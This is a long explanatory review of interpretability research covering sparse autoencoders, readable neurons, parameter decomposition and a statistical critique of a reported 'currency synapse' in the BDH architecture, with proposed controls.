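SAEs trained on the same activity can learn different features, though they should learn the same ones if they find the concepts a model really uses. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across runs. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up a model's activity but not a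 complete list of the features it uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, and most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. This percentage isn't directly comparable with the earlier one, since the models and the SAEs differ in size.

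The features that reappeared also had more effect on the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features are active less often, but removing the stable ones still did much more damage. Unstable features tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Across runs, they occupied roughly the same region of the model's activity but divided it up differently. Concepts that strongly affect the model's predictions are therefore more likely to reappear when the random start changes, and researchers can check this by training several SAEs.

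BDH's synapses have an advantage over learned features. Two researchers who study the same trained model will calculate the same value for the same synapse, because the calculation doesn't involve a second network. Kosowski and colleagues found a currency synapse in a single model, so their result doesn't show whether a BDH model trained from another random start would also have one.

### Random networks can pass the same tests

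A more serious criticism is that features can look meaningful even when the model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models, after replacing the models' trained weights with random numbers. In many settings, especially with larger models, the features scored about as well on interpretability as those from the trained models. As a control, they kept a model's trained weights but gave each occurrence of a token a new random input, and scores fell close to chance.

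A random network still produces similar activity each time it receives the same word. A feature for "yen" could therefore appear in a network that has learned nothing about money, and its label would be accurate. The currency feature in GPT-2 is vulnerable to this objection because it is computed from activity that no layer has processed yet.

Heap and colleagues also found a difference that the usual scores missed. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, which suggests they were more abstract, while in random models they still responded to only one or a few tokens. A feature that is active on "pound", "livre" and "euro", but not on "pound" as a weight, would be hard to explain without training.

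Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model but restricted the SAE. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting point.

| Test | Normal SAE | Restricted SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in activity that the copy reproduces | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognising a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

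These results are less damaging than they look, because directions that stayed "close" to their starting points could still learn a lot. Each direction needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction can meet this condition and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a direction chosen by training that is at right angles to the starting point. When the directions couldn't move at all, the copy reproduced only 0.58 of the variation, and the score for changing facts fell to around 0.6. The score for recognising a concept barely changed, so a good score on that test is weak evidence that an SAE has found real features.

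Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activity from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of SAE they tested recovered only 7–9% of the features, though their reconstructions of the activity captured 71% of its variation. The fourth, which allows a fixed number of active features per token, recovered 43%. The SAEs missed mostly rare features. Korznikov and colleagues present this work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a rejection of the method. Shi and colleagues point to a stricter test, controlling a known circuit by editing a few features. SAEs with frozen random directions did markedly worse on this test.

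The same control would be worth running on BDH. With 151 million pairs in a head, a search might find a synapse that separates currency sentences from others even in a model with random weights. It is much less likely that such a synapse would respond to both "British Pound" and "livre sterling".

### Simple probes often do as well or better

If SAEs find the right concepts, they should make those concepts easier to detect. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 tasks, such as recognising whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For each task, they trained classifiers, called probes, on the activity of the model Gemma 2 9B. Some probes used SAE features, and others used the raw activity with standard methods such as logistic regression.

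They then imagined a practitioner who tries every method and keeps the one that does best on validation data. With SAE probes among the options, this practitioner would choose one for 14 of the 113 tasks and get slightly worse results on average than without them. SAE probes gave no average benefit when training examples were scarce, when one class was rare or when some labels were wrong. They often did worse than logistic regression when the test sentences differed from the training sentences, for example by being in another language.

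A similar gap appears when researchers try to change what a model does. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) review 138 studies, including one in which researchers made a Llama model answer in a chosen language. Adding the average difference in raw activity between languages scored 84.5, while the same approach with SAE features scored 42.3. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not be responsible for the whole difference.

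The usual reply is that a probe needs someone to name the concept and supply labelled examples, while an SAE can suggest concepts nobody had considered. Lamsiyah and colleagues accept this as a reason to keep using SAEs for exploration. They also stress that a feature can be accurately labelled, or useful for controlling a model, without being part of how the model normally works.

This reply doesn't support the case for the currency synapse, because Kosowski and colleagues named the concept in advance and used labelled sentences to find it. Their search is in effect a probe limited to one number. The natural comparison is logistic regression on the activity of BDH's neurons, trained on the same sentences. If the regression detected currencies much better than the synapse did, someone who only wanted to know whether a text was about money would have little reason to read the synapse.

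## Two further views: reading neurons as they are, and learning parts of the weights

Researchers train SAEs because they expect a model's own neurons to mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that most neurons in ordinary modern networks don't mix concepts this way, so there is little need to replace them with learned features. Another group at Goodfire uses learned units but looks for them in the model's trained weights instead of its activity.

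### The early evidence from image models

Much of the early case for superposition came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit there in which a car detector seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing cars as a pattern across those neurons, for later neurons to decode. Cammarata now says that no later neuron decodes the pattern. This was the only circuit of its kind they showed, and as far as he knows, nobody has published another.

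He also retrained InceptionV1. In the original, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After he added architectural improvements that help deep layers learn, keeping the model size and training data the same, 99–100% of them were. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. The smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for different kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons caused superposition, neurons in the smaller networks should have combined unrelated things instead.

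This is good evidence about InceptionV1, because only the architecture changed. It doesn't settle the question for language models, which have to cover far more subjects than an image classifier.

### Neurons in large language models

A neuron in most modern language models can have positive or negative activity, and each sign, or "pole", can have its own role. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main role, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related roles, and about 2–4% are not yet understood.

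These figures are far higher than earlier ones. In 2023, the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its loosest measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

Counting a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate poles also makes neurons look more interpretable. A neuron whose activity is positive for boats and negative for tax law would count as two clean poles, although the neuron as a whole has two unrelated meanings. Activities in BDH are never negative, so its neurons can't use sign to separate two meanings.

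Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron's role branches out during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it detected unrelated things.

A person could connect almost any two topics through enough intermediate steps, so this explanation is convincing only when someone has followed the neuron through training, as Cammarata has done for some neurons. Knowing how the neuron came to respond to both "iy" and "do it yourself" also doesn't tell an observer which of them is in the text.

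He warns against relying too heavily on the 90% figure, which he kept in the essay because early reviewers wanted at least a rough number. The figure depends on how much weak activity a researcher counts and on what counts as one job, such as whether similar idioms in two languages are one or two. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The figure also depends on the tools, since some of that neuron's "unrelated jobs" turned out to be cases where the next word was "boat", which the tool had missed because it looked only at earlier text.

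### How well descriptions of neurons hold up

Tigges and colleagues tested descriptions of neurons in a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many blocks of neurons. AI agents ran experiments on a neuron and wrote a short description, which had to pass three tests:

- A language model used the description to judge whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the comparison passages were random text.
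- A language model predicted the neuron's activity token by token. Where the neuron is strongly active, putting these predictions in place of the real values repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.
- An agent wrote text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy because it uses random text, where even a vague description such as "American places" would do well on a neuron for Colorado. The second test is harder because the predicted values have to work inside the model. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic. They divide each neuron's behaviour into "modes", groups of cases in which the neuron has a similar function, and find that most neurons have only one mode or one dominant mode.

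These descriptions work best for strong activity. Tigges and colleagues defend this focus by showing that the model needs little else. When they kept only the strongest 7.8% of activities in the chosen experts, the prediction error rose by 2.9%. inneratom-ai replies that the number of neurons matters as well as the share. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needs about 14,000 neurons per token to stay within that error limit. The largest needs about 286,000, so fully explaining one of its predictions would involve hundreds of thousands of labels, even if every label were perfect.

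inneratom-ai also found that in two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' selectivity came from the router. Neurons looked selective partly because the router had already sorted the tokens, and a standard clustering method that grouped the same tokens made them look almost as selective. The check has yet to be run on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, as has inneratom-ai's planned test of the 90% claim.

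In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous author testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts the Goodfire results come from. People want to interpret models partly to anticipate unexpected behaviour, so descriptions should also hold for nonsense, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt.

Other groups have found neurons useful without claiming that each has only one meaning. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for describing a model as SAE features, which removes one reason for preferring SAEs. Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the output and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Such a neuron can still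 be polysemantic if it contributes different concepts in different texts.

Neurons are also reasonably useful in practice. In a companion article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by their descriptions and effects, without training a detector. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

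### What readable neurons would mean for BDH

If most neurons in ordinary Transformers are readable, a model doesn't need a special architecture to have readable parts. The selectivity of BDH's synapses would also be less remarkable, because a synapse can inherit it from a single neuron.

Suppose neuron A is active in y only for currencies, and neuron C is active in x on half of all tokens, whatever the topic. Their product is nonzero only when the text mentions a currency, so the synapse is perfectly selective, but only because of A. A's synapses with any other neurons that are sometimes active at the same time would be just as selective. A single currency neuron could therefore produce thousands of currency synapses in a head with 12,288 neurons.

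Researchers could check this by looking at the other synapses of the two neurons that Kosowski and colleagues identified. If most of one neuron's synapses also separate currency sentences from the rest, that neuron is the real detector. If only a few do, the pairing of the two neurons matters. A search for the best synapse among 151 million can't distinguish these cases, because it would succeed in both.

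### How a table of weights can be a sum of simple parts

Even in a network with readable neurons, a single trained weight may have no clear meaning. Parameter decomposition tries to solve this by dividing a table of weights into learned parts, each spread over many entries.

Take a table that turns two input numbers into two output numbers. Currencies appear in the input as (1, 1) and dogs as (1, −1). The table W is the sum of a part A, which handles currencies, and a part B, which handles dogs:

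| Trained weight | Value in W | From part A | From part B |
|---|---|---|---|
| input 1 to output 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| input 2 to output 1 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| input 1 to output 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| input 2 to output 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

For currencies, W gives (3 − 1, 1 + 3) = (2, 4). This comes entirely from part A, since part B gives (0, 0). For dogs, W gives (4, −2), which comes entirely from part B. Each part handles one concept, but every entry of W combines both parts. Setting the −1 to zero would change the output for currencies to (3, 4) and the output for dogs to (3, −2), so this one weight affects both concepts.

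Both parts are rank-one tables, meaning each reads one pattern from the input and writes one pattern to the output. Part A adds the two inputs and writes the sum to the two outputs in the ratio 1 to 2. Part B takes the difference between the inputs and writes it in the ratio 2 to −1.

The same table could be split in other ways, such as into its top and bottom rows, which are also rank-one tables. But currencies and dogs would then each need both rows, whereas the first split needs only one part for each. Parameter decomposition selects for splits that need the fewest parts on each input. The weights alone don't determine which split is best by that measure, so the method also requires text.

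### How the parts are learned

Attribution-based parameter decomposition, the first of these methods, gives each part a value for every trained weight in the model. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each part contributes to the output. It then runs the model with only the most important parts and adjusts them to keep the output close to the original model's. This takes a lot of memory because every part is as large as the whole model. Ten thousand parts of a model with 67 million weights would contain 670 billion numbers.

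*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses rank-one parts of individual tables instead. For a table of 768 by 3,072, such a part takes 3,840 numbers instead of about 2.4 million. The newest version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), comes from Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. It writes each table as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + … + Δ

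where v is the pattern that a part reads, u is the pattern that it writes, and Δ is whatever the parts leave out. Training then repeats these steps:

1. A second network estimates an importance g for each part at each token, from 0 (not needed) to 1 (essential).
2. The method multiplies each part by a strength between g and 1. An essential part stays fully on, while an unneeded part can have any strength from 0 to 1.
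3. It runs the model with these altered tables and measures how far the predictions move from the original ones.
4. It adjusts the parts and the importance estimates to reduce this difference while keeping importances low.

The stochastic version chooses the strengths at random. VPD also uses an optimiser to search for the strengths that do the most damage. In the earlier example, B has an importance of 0 for currencies, and the output stays at (2, 4) whatever strength B is given.

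Varying the strengths is a stricter test than switching off all unneeded parts together. Suppose one part adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so both would seem unnecessary. But removing either one alone changes the output, so the stricter test counts both as important.

It also discourages splitting one general part into many narrow copies, with only one marked as important at a time. When the method switches the other copies back on at random, their outputs add up and make the prediction wrong.

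VPD minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

loss = β₁ (error at the most damaging strengths) + β₂ (error at random strengths) + β₃ (total importance) + β₄ (frequency penalty) + β₅ (size of Δ)

The frequency penalty separates unrelated jobs that fit into one rank-one table. For a part that is essential on n tokens in a batch, the penalty is proportional to n × log₂(1 + n). If one part does two unrelated jobs, each on a different 100 tokens, this product is 200 × log₂(201), or about 1,530. With two separate parts, the total is 2 × 100 × log₂(101), or about 1,332. Total importance is 200 either way, so the importance term alone gives no reason to separate the jobs.

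Even so, Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some parts had two unrelated functions, one when the pattern they read was strongly positive and one when it was strongly negative, like a neuron with two poles. This suggests that learned parts of the weights can be polysemantic too.

### From toy networks to a language model

Researchers can test parameter decomposition on toy networks whose mechanisms they already know. In the pentagon network of Elhage and colleagues, the table that compresses five features into two numbers should split into five parts, one per feature, though it has only two rows. Bushnaq and colleagues report that the method can recover the mechanisms of toy models, including ones with superposition.

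They then applied VPD to a four-layer Transformer with 67 million weights, trained on the Pile, a large text collection. They divided 24 weight tables into parts, which were all the tables except those that convert tokens to and from numbers. The method could use up to 38,912 parts, but only 9,972 remained in use. On average, 205 of these, or 2.1%, had an importance above zero at a given token.

| Parts switched on | Prediction error | Share of the original training that gives the same error |
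|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All learned parts, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Every part at a random strength between its importance and 1 | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The learned parts together reproduce the model almost perfectly. With only the few parts that VPD selects for each token, the model predicts considerably worse, about as well as it did after 12% of its training.

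The search for damaging strengths is a harder test. After 20 steps, the KL divergence from the original predictions (0 for identical predictions) was 0.83, and after 160 steps it was 25. The search can only change parts to the extent that VPD rated them unimportant, so changing some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts can destroy the output. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such a search isn't necessarily desirable, but acknowledge that this decomposition is "clearly not at all robust" to long searches.

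VPD compares well with transcoders on splitting. When the number of available parts varied eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 by a stricter count, while larger transcoders used more features. VPD also needed fewer active units for a given error when each method used its usual training objective, but not when the objectives matched. Even so, it did better than the other methods on tests that differed from its training. When a language model had to pick which of five passages didn't activate a unit, VPD's parts scored about as well as ordinary transcoder features once the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

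The clearest examples come from attention. In the second layer, one part of the query weights responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs, and one part of the key weights responds to "it". Together, they detect phrases such as "it is". Another pair directs attention to recent tokens. Removing its query part sharply reduced attention to those tokens in several heads, while removing other query parts had little effect. Each of these parts is spread across all six heads, so studying one head at a time would reveal only a portion of the mechanism.

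These pairs are a Transformer's nearest equivalent to a readable synapse, but each member of a pair is a learned pattern instead of a neuron, and the link between them is fixed by training.

Bushnaq and colleagues also edited parts by hand to change how the model predicts emotions. They call this a proof of concept, and it is evidence that the parts can be used to control the model.

### Where neurons and weights may differ

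The two Goodfire projects can both be right. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026), who also worked on VPD, expects a form of superposition in the list of numbers that carries information between layers, but not in the MLP neurons. One of her reasons is that VPD found fewer parts in use in the MLP layers than there are neurons. The model has 4 × 3,072 = 12,288 MLP neurons, but only 9,972 parts in use, even counting those for attention. If the neurons were packed with extra concepts, we would expect more parts than neurons. This is suggestive, but VPD may have missed rare parts, and the parts it selects for each token don't fully reproduce the model.

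If Linsefors is right, a neuron can be readable even when the trained weights that feed it are not, because those weights take their input from a crowded list. BDH's neurons all communicate through 256 numbers, which are crowded in a similar way.

Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, looks at groups of neurons instead. His method gradually suppresses a group and records which other neurons change. It suppresses the group by adjusting the input, because setting neurons to zero can create a combination of activities that the network would never produce. He tested the method on tiny networks that sort points into the four quadrants of a plane. In networks with hand-chosen weights, it recovered the designed pathways. It found at most 23 links between ordered groups of neurons (counting single neurons and pairs) in these networks and up to 365 in trained ones. However, networks with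 random weights gave numbers similar to those of the trained networks. The method maps causal links and doesn't assign a concept to each pair or group, so it doesn't directly support reading a pair of neurons as a currency detector.

### Synapses as entries in a larger pattern

Parameter decomposition works on any architecture, so researchers could apply it to BDH's trained tables. The product y xᵀ that BDH adds to its synapses at each token is also a rank-one table, like parts A and B. Apart from fading and rotation, the memory is therefore a sum of rank-one tables, one for each token, and a single synapse is one entry in that sum.

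If 5% of a head's 12,288 neurons are active in y and 5% in x, one token changes about 614 × 614, or 377,000, synapses in that head. A mention of the pound would raise the currency synapse along with hundreds of thousands of others. The meaningful unit might be the whole pattern of changes, with the currency synapse as one of its more distinctive entries. An observer could still use that synapse as a quick indicator of the pattern if few other patterns raise it.

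## Does a synapse that responds to a concept stand for it?

Calling a synapse a "currency synapse" implies that, in text not yet tested, it will strengthen when a sentence mentions the Hungarian forint and stay weak during a debate on steel tariffs. The published evidence supports the first prediction much better than the second.

### Reading the test on 100 sentences

In the test by Kosowski and colleagues, the synapse had a higher value for the currency sentence in 2,368 of 2,500 pairs, or about 95%. By the standard formula, that gives a rank-biserial correlation of 0.89. The reported correlation is 0.86, which would correspond to 93% of pairs.

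The paper gives only the totals, so we can't tell what kind of mistakes the synapse makes. In 132 pairs, the political sentence scored higher than the currency sentence. This could happen if three political sentences each outscored 44 currency sentences, which would mean the synapse also responds to something other than currencies. A person might identify that other trigger by reading the three sentences. The same total could come from three currency sentences that each scored below 44 political ones, which would mean the synapse misses some mentions of currencies.

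The political sentences help to rule out one trivial explanation, that the synapse just responds to the letters "euro". Sentences about European politics probably often contain "Europe" or "European", so a synapse that responded to those letters would not separate the two sets well.

### Could the search have succeeded by luck?

One objection is that Kosowski and colleagues picked this synapse from an enormous number of candidates. If 151 million synapses had nothing to do with currencies and varied independently, the best of them on 100 sentences would still be expected to rank the currency sentence higher in a little over 80% of pairs. If the researchers had chosen a synapse using the same sentences they tested it on, a result of 80% would have been no evidence that it responds to currencies.

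The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, is to multiply the p-value by the number of candidates. It is valid even when the candidates are related. That number depends on what the search covered. A single head has about 151 million pairs. But the published code divides only the x activities among heads. The model combines the y activities of all heads before it writes them into memory, so the first neuron of a synapse could be any of the 49,152.

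| Candidates | Number of pairs | Upper limit on p after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Both neurons in one head | 151 million | 0.0000015 |
| First neuron in any head | 604 million | 0.000006 |
| All pairs in all eight layers | 19.3 billion | 0.0002 |

These limits are based on the paper's statement that p is below 10⁻¹⁴. All of them are far below the usual threshold of 0.05. A limit would reach that threshold only if the search had covered about five trillion candidates.

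The correction may be unnecessary. The paper presents the 100 sentences as a check on a synapse that the researchers had already found. If they found it using other sentences, the original p-value does not need correcting.

The test's weak point is that it treats the sentences as independent, but ChatGPT generated all of them and some may be repetitive. If they amounted to only 25 independent sentences of each kind, with the same 95% separation, p would be about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about 0.06 after multiplying by 151 million. That multiplication is needed only if the search and the test used the same sentences, so luck remains an unlikely explanation.

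A small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference in a synapse's values between the two sets of sentences, but something other than topic, such as sentence length, could still cause it. A synapse adds up activity over a text, so if the currency sentences were longer, many synapses would reach higher values on them whatever their topic.

### What the political sentences leave open

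A contrast set can only rule out alternative explanations that its examples test. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) describe this problem in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, for a search much like the one in BDH. They looked for more than 100 concepts in seven language models, using classifiers limited to a few neurons or just one. If a researcher looks for a politician neuron by comparing politicians' names with other people's names, a neuron for anything political will also pass, and if the comparison is with random words, a neuron for people in general will pass.

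The currency test has the same weakness. A synapse for money, banking, trade or prices would probably score higher on sentences about currencies than on sentences about politics. Other contrast sentences could separate these possibilities:

| Contrast sentence | What the synapse may track if it also rises here |
|---|---|
| The committee approved next year's budget. | public finance |
| The tariff on imported steel will double. | trade |
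| Parliament voted on 340 amendments. | numbers |
| Support for the motion rose sharply in May. | things that rise and fall |
| The recipe needs a pound of flour. | the word "pound" |

The fourth row matters because the paper's example sentences are all about one currency gaining against another. A synapse for exchange rates, or for gains and losses in general, could also respond to them. With only one value per sentence, we can't tell which words raised it. Gurnee and colleagues point out the same limit for a neuron that responds to French, since an average over a whole text can't distinguish a neuron for French nouns from one for French verbs.

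The synapse might also respond to country names. Pathway claims that it remembers the US dollar as a currency "rather than the US as a country". Sentences about the United States that don't mention money would test this. Automatic labels can mix up the two ideas. Neuronpedia lists a feature in GPT-2 small that one language model labelled as references to currency, particularly US dollars, and another labelled as references to the United States.

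The test also didn't count how many other concepts raise the synapse. Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, separate two properties that are easy to confuse. A neuron's saliency for a concept is the strength of the statistical link between them, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its selectivity is that saliency divided by the sum of its saliencies for every concept in the study:

selectivity = saliency for this concept / total saliency for all concepts

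A synapse's measured selectivity depends on which concepts the researcher considers. Suppose a synapse has a saliency of 0.60 for currencies and 0.02 for parliamentary procedure. If the researcher considers only these two, its selectivity is 0.60 / 0.62, or 97%. If the researcher adds banking at 0.50, trade at 0.40 and numbers at 0.30, its selectivity falls to 0.60 / 1.82, or 33%, although the synapse hasn't changed. Knauer and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. In their experiment, a model that predicts outcomes for emergency patients appeared more selective for 24 broad groups of diagnoses than for hundreds of narrow ones, partly because the shorter list inflates the measure.

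Under 1% of that model's neurons passed a test for both properties. The test also offers a better way to correct for a large search. The researchers shuffled the concept labels many times and recorded the best score any neuron reached by chance. The same could be done with BDH by shuffling the labels on the currency and political sentences and repeating the whole search each time. If the best synapse for the real labels outscored the best one from nearly every shuffle, the result would be unlikely to be luck, however many candidates the search had covered.

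### Why most alarms could still be false

The currency test used equal numbers of sentences that mention a currency and sentences that don't. In ordinary text, most sentences don't mention one, which changes how useful the synapse is to an observer.

Suppose 2% of sentences mention currencies, and an alarm goes off whenever the synapse passes some threshold. It goes off for 90% of currency sentences and 10% of the others. In 10,000 sentences, it will go off for 180 of the 200 that mention currencies and 980 of the 9,800 that don't, so only 180 of 1,160 alarms, about 16%, will be right.

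If the synapse's values follow bell curves of equal width in both sets, the 95% separation would imply slightly worse rates than these. Under the same assumption, if the threshold were raised so that only 1% of other sentences passed it, about half of the alarms would be correct, but only about 48% of currency sentences would be caught.

The share of correct alarms also depends on how often the text mentions currencies. In a budget debate where 20% of sentences mention them, 69% of alarms at the original threshold would be correct, so the synapse could be a decent monitor there even if it is a poor one in other settings.

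If 2% of sentences mention the concept and the alarm catches 90% of them, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.2% for nine alarms in ten to be right. Fifty control sentences are too few to establish a rate that low, because even if none had set off the alarm, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 6%. Showing that the rate is below 0.2% would take about 1,500 control sentences with no false alarms, all drawn from the kind of text the observer wants to monitor.

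False alarms can also help correct a label. When a detector catches most examples of a concept but is usually wrong when it fires, Gurnee and colleagues suggest two explanations: the neurons respond to several unrelated things, or they represent something broader than the concept. Reading the false alarms would help decide between these explanations. If they were mostly about banks and trade, "finance" would be a better name for the synapse. A mixture of finance, fishing and road safety would suggest that the synapse is polysemantic.

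### What researchers learned from selective neurons

Researchers had similar disputes about neurons long before BDH. The clearest warning comes from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), a study of an earlier language model from Google. The researchers collected the ten sentences that activated a neuron most strongly and looked for a shared pattern. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, its top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described people taking out documents, business cards or walkie-talkies.

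Any one of these collections alone would have suggested a clear but wrong label. Across four collections, the neurons examined averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each. Random directions in the model's activity looked as meaningful as neurons. Both annotators found a pattern for 82% of random directions and 80% of neurons, compared with 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to BERT grouping similar sentences together, so that the top ten sentences for almost any direction resemble one another. Each collection of text also covers only a narrow part of the language. The researchers distinguish a global concept, which a direction tracks in any text, from a dataset-level concept, which it tracks only within one kind of text.

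The BDH experiment avoids part of this problem because Kosowski and colleagues compared sentences with and without a concept, whereas a list of top sentences doesn't show whether a neuron stays silent when it should. But their model learned from parliamentary debates, and their test sentences were about currencies and politics, so the synapse could be tracking a dataset-level concept. That might be enough for monitoring only parliamentary text, but it wouldn't support a general claim that the synapse stands for currencies. A better test would use news reports, novels and recipes, preferably with a model trained on such text.

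Other work suggests that some neurons are selective. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in the middle layers of language models that seemed dedicated to a broad context, such as whether the text was Python code. In early layers, many neurons responded to unrelated words, and the model represented compounds such as "social security" through combinations of these neurons. Even for the best examples, the researchers say conclusive statements about monosemanticity "remain methodologically out of reach". A finite test can rule out more alternatives, but it can't show that a neuron responds to nothing else.

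A second line of research tested whether selective neurons matter more than others. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos and colleagues (2018) measured how strongly units in image classifiers favoured one class of image and what happened when units were removed. Selective units were no more important than unselective ones. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, more selective units were less important, with a correlation of −0.43. Early layers accounted for most of this correlation, and later layers showed no relationship.

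*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reviews a later study that confirmed the result for single units but also tested removing many units together. Selectivity seemed mildly beneficial in that second test, perhaps because other units can compensate when only one is missing. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, argue that removing units from a trained network can't show whether the network needed selectivity to begin with. They therefore penalised selectivity during training, and found that networks could do without it and sometimes did better.

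The importance of selective neurons also depends on the stage of training and on what they select for. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selective neurons appear early in training, and that removing them then does more damage than removing them later. Leavitt and Morcos mention a study in which units selective for line orientation were more important than others.

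All of these experiments used image classifiers, so their results may not hold in BDH. But they do show that a high selectivity score is not evidence that a network relies on the unit.

### Four missing controls

Kosowski and colleagues report how well the synapse separates the sentences, but they don't compare it with anything else. Four comparisons would help show how much of the result comes from synapses, from training or from BDH's design.

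| Compare the synapse with | If the alternative does equally well | If the synapse does clearly better |
|---|---|---|
| Each of its two neurons alone | One neuron already detects currencies | Pairing the neurons adds selectivity |
| The best synapse in an untrained BDH | Training isn't needed for the result | Training produced the selectivity |
| A linear probe on BDH's neurons | The synapse captures about as much as the probe can find | The synapse holds something the probe misses, such as a combination of two neurons |
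| An SAE feature in a Transformer trained on the same text | BDH has no clear advantage in selectivity | BDH may make this concept easier to isolate |

Comparing the synapse with the activity of its two neurons on the last letter of a sentence would be unfair, because only the synapse has a memory. A fair comparison would add up each neuron's activity over the sentence, with the same fading or rotation that affects the synapse.

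A synapse in an untrained BDH might pass the test by responding to particular spellings, as with SAEs on random networks. The untrained model would therefore be most informative as a control if we searched for a synapse using English sentences and tested it on French ones.

A linear probe combines many neurons, so it will often do better than a single synapse. A small gap would make the synapse a compact summary of what the model retains about currencies, while a large gap would mean that most of that information lies elsewhere. With thousands of neurons and only 100 sentences, a probe can fit the examples perfectly by chance, so the comparison has to use new sentences.

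To compare the SAE feature fairly with the currency synapse, researchers would need to train the Transformer on the same parliamentary debates until it reached a similar prediction error, because a better language model may have clearer concepts whatever its architecture. They would also need to add up the feature's activity over each sentence, as they would for the neurons. A good SAE feature would show that a readable unit for currencies can be found without a brain-inspired network, though finding it requires training a second network, the SAE. It wouldn't show that the currency synapse is a mistake.

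These comparisons also need more than the one trained BDH model in which Kosowski and colleagues describe the currency synapse. The numbering of neurons is arbitrary, so the same pair wouldn't have the same role in another model, and each model would need a new search for a synapse that does equally well. If the search succeeded in only one model out of ten, the original synapse would look like an isolated case, but success in all ten, for dozens of concepts chosen in advance, would make the broader claim about BDH much more convincing.

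### No independent repetition so far

No one appears to have published an independent replication of the synapse test as of early December 2026. The notebooks that Kosowski and colleagues planned to release don't seem to be available either. The main page of Pathway's code repository, *BDH (Dragon Hatchling)*, didn't mention them in September 2026. Pathway describes the repository as a reference implementation, and the page explains how to install the software and train a model on a small sample of Shakespeare.

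Outside developers have trained BDH models, but they weren't looking for concept synapses. CodeSOTA's *Dragon Hatchling, trained in Polish* (2026) describes a model with 25.3 million trained weights that learned from 100 million bytes of Polish. Its prediction error fell from 5.6 to 1.41, and it produces plausible Polish sentences. CodeSOTA lists the original synapse result as "observed", a step below the findings it calls "supported", and recommends choosing the concepts in advance, adding negative controls and training from several random starts.

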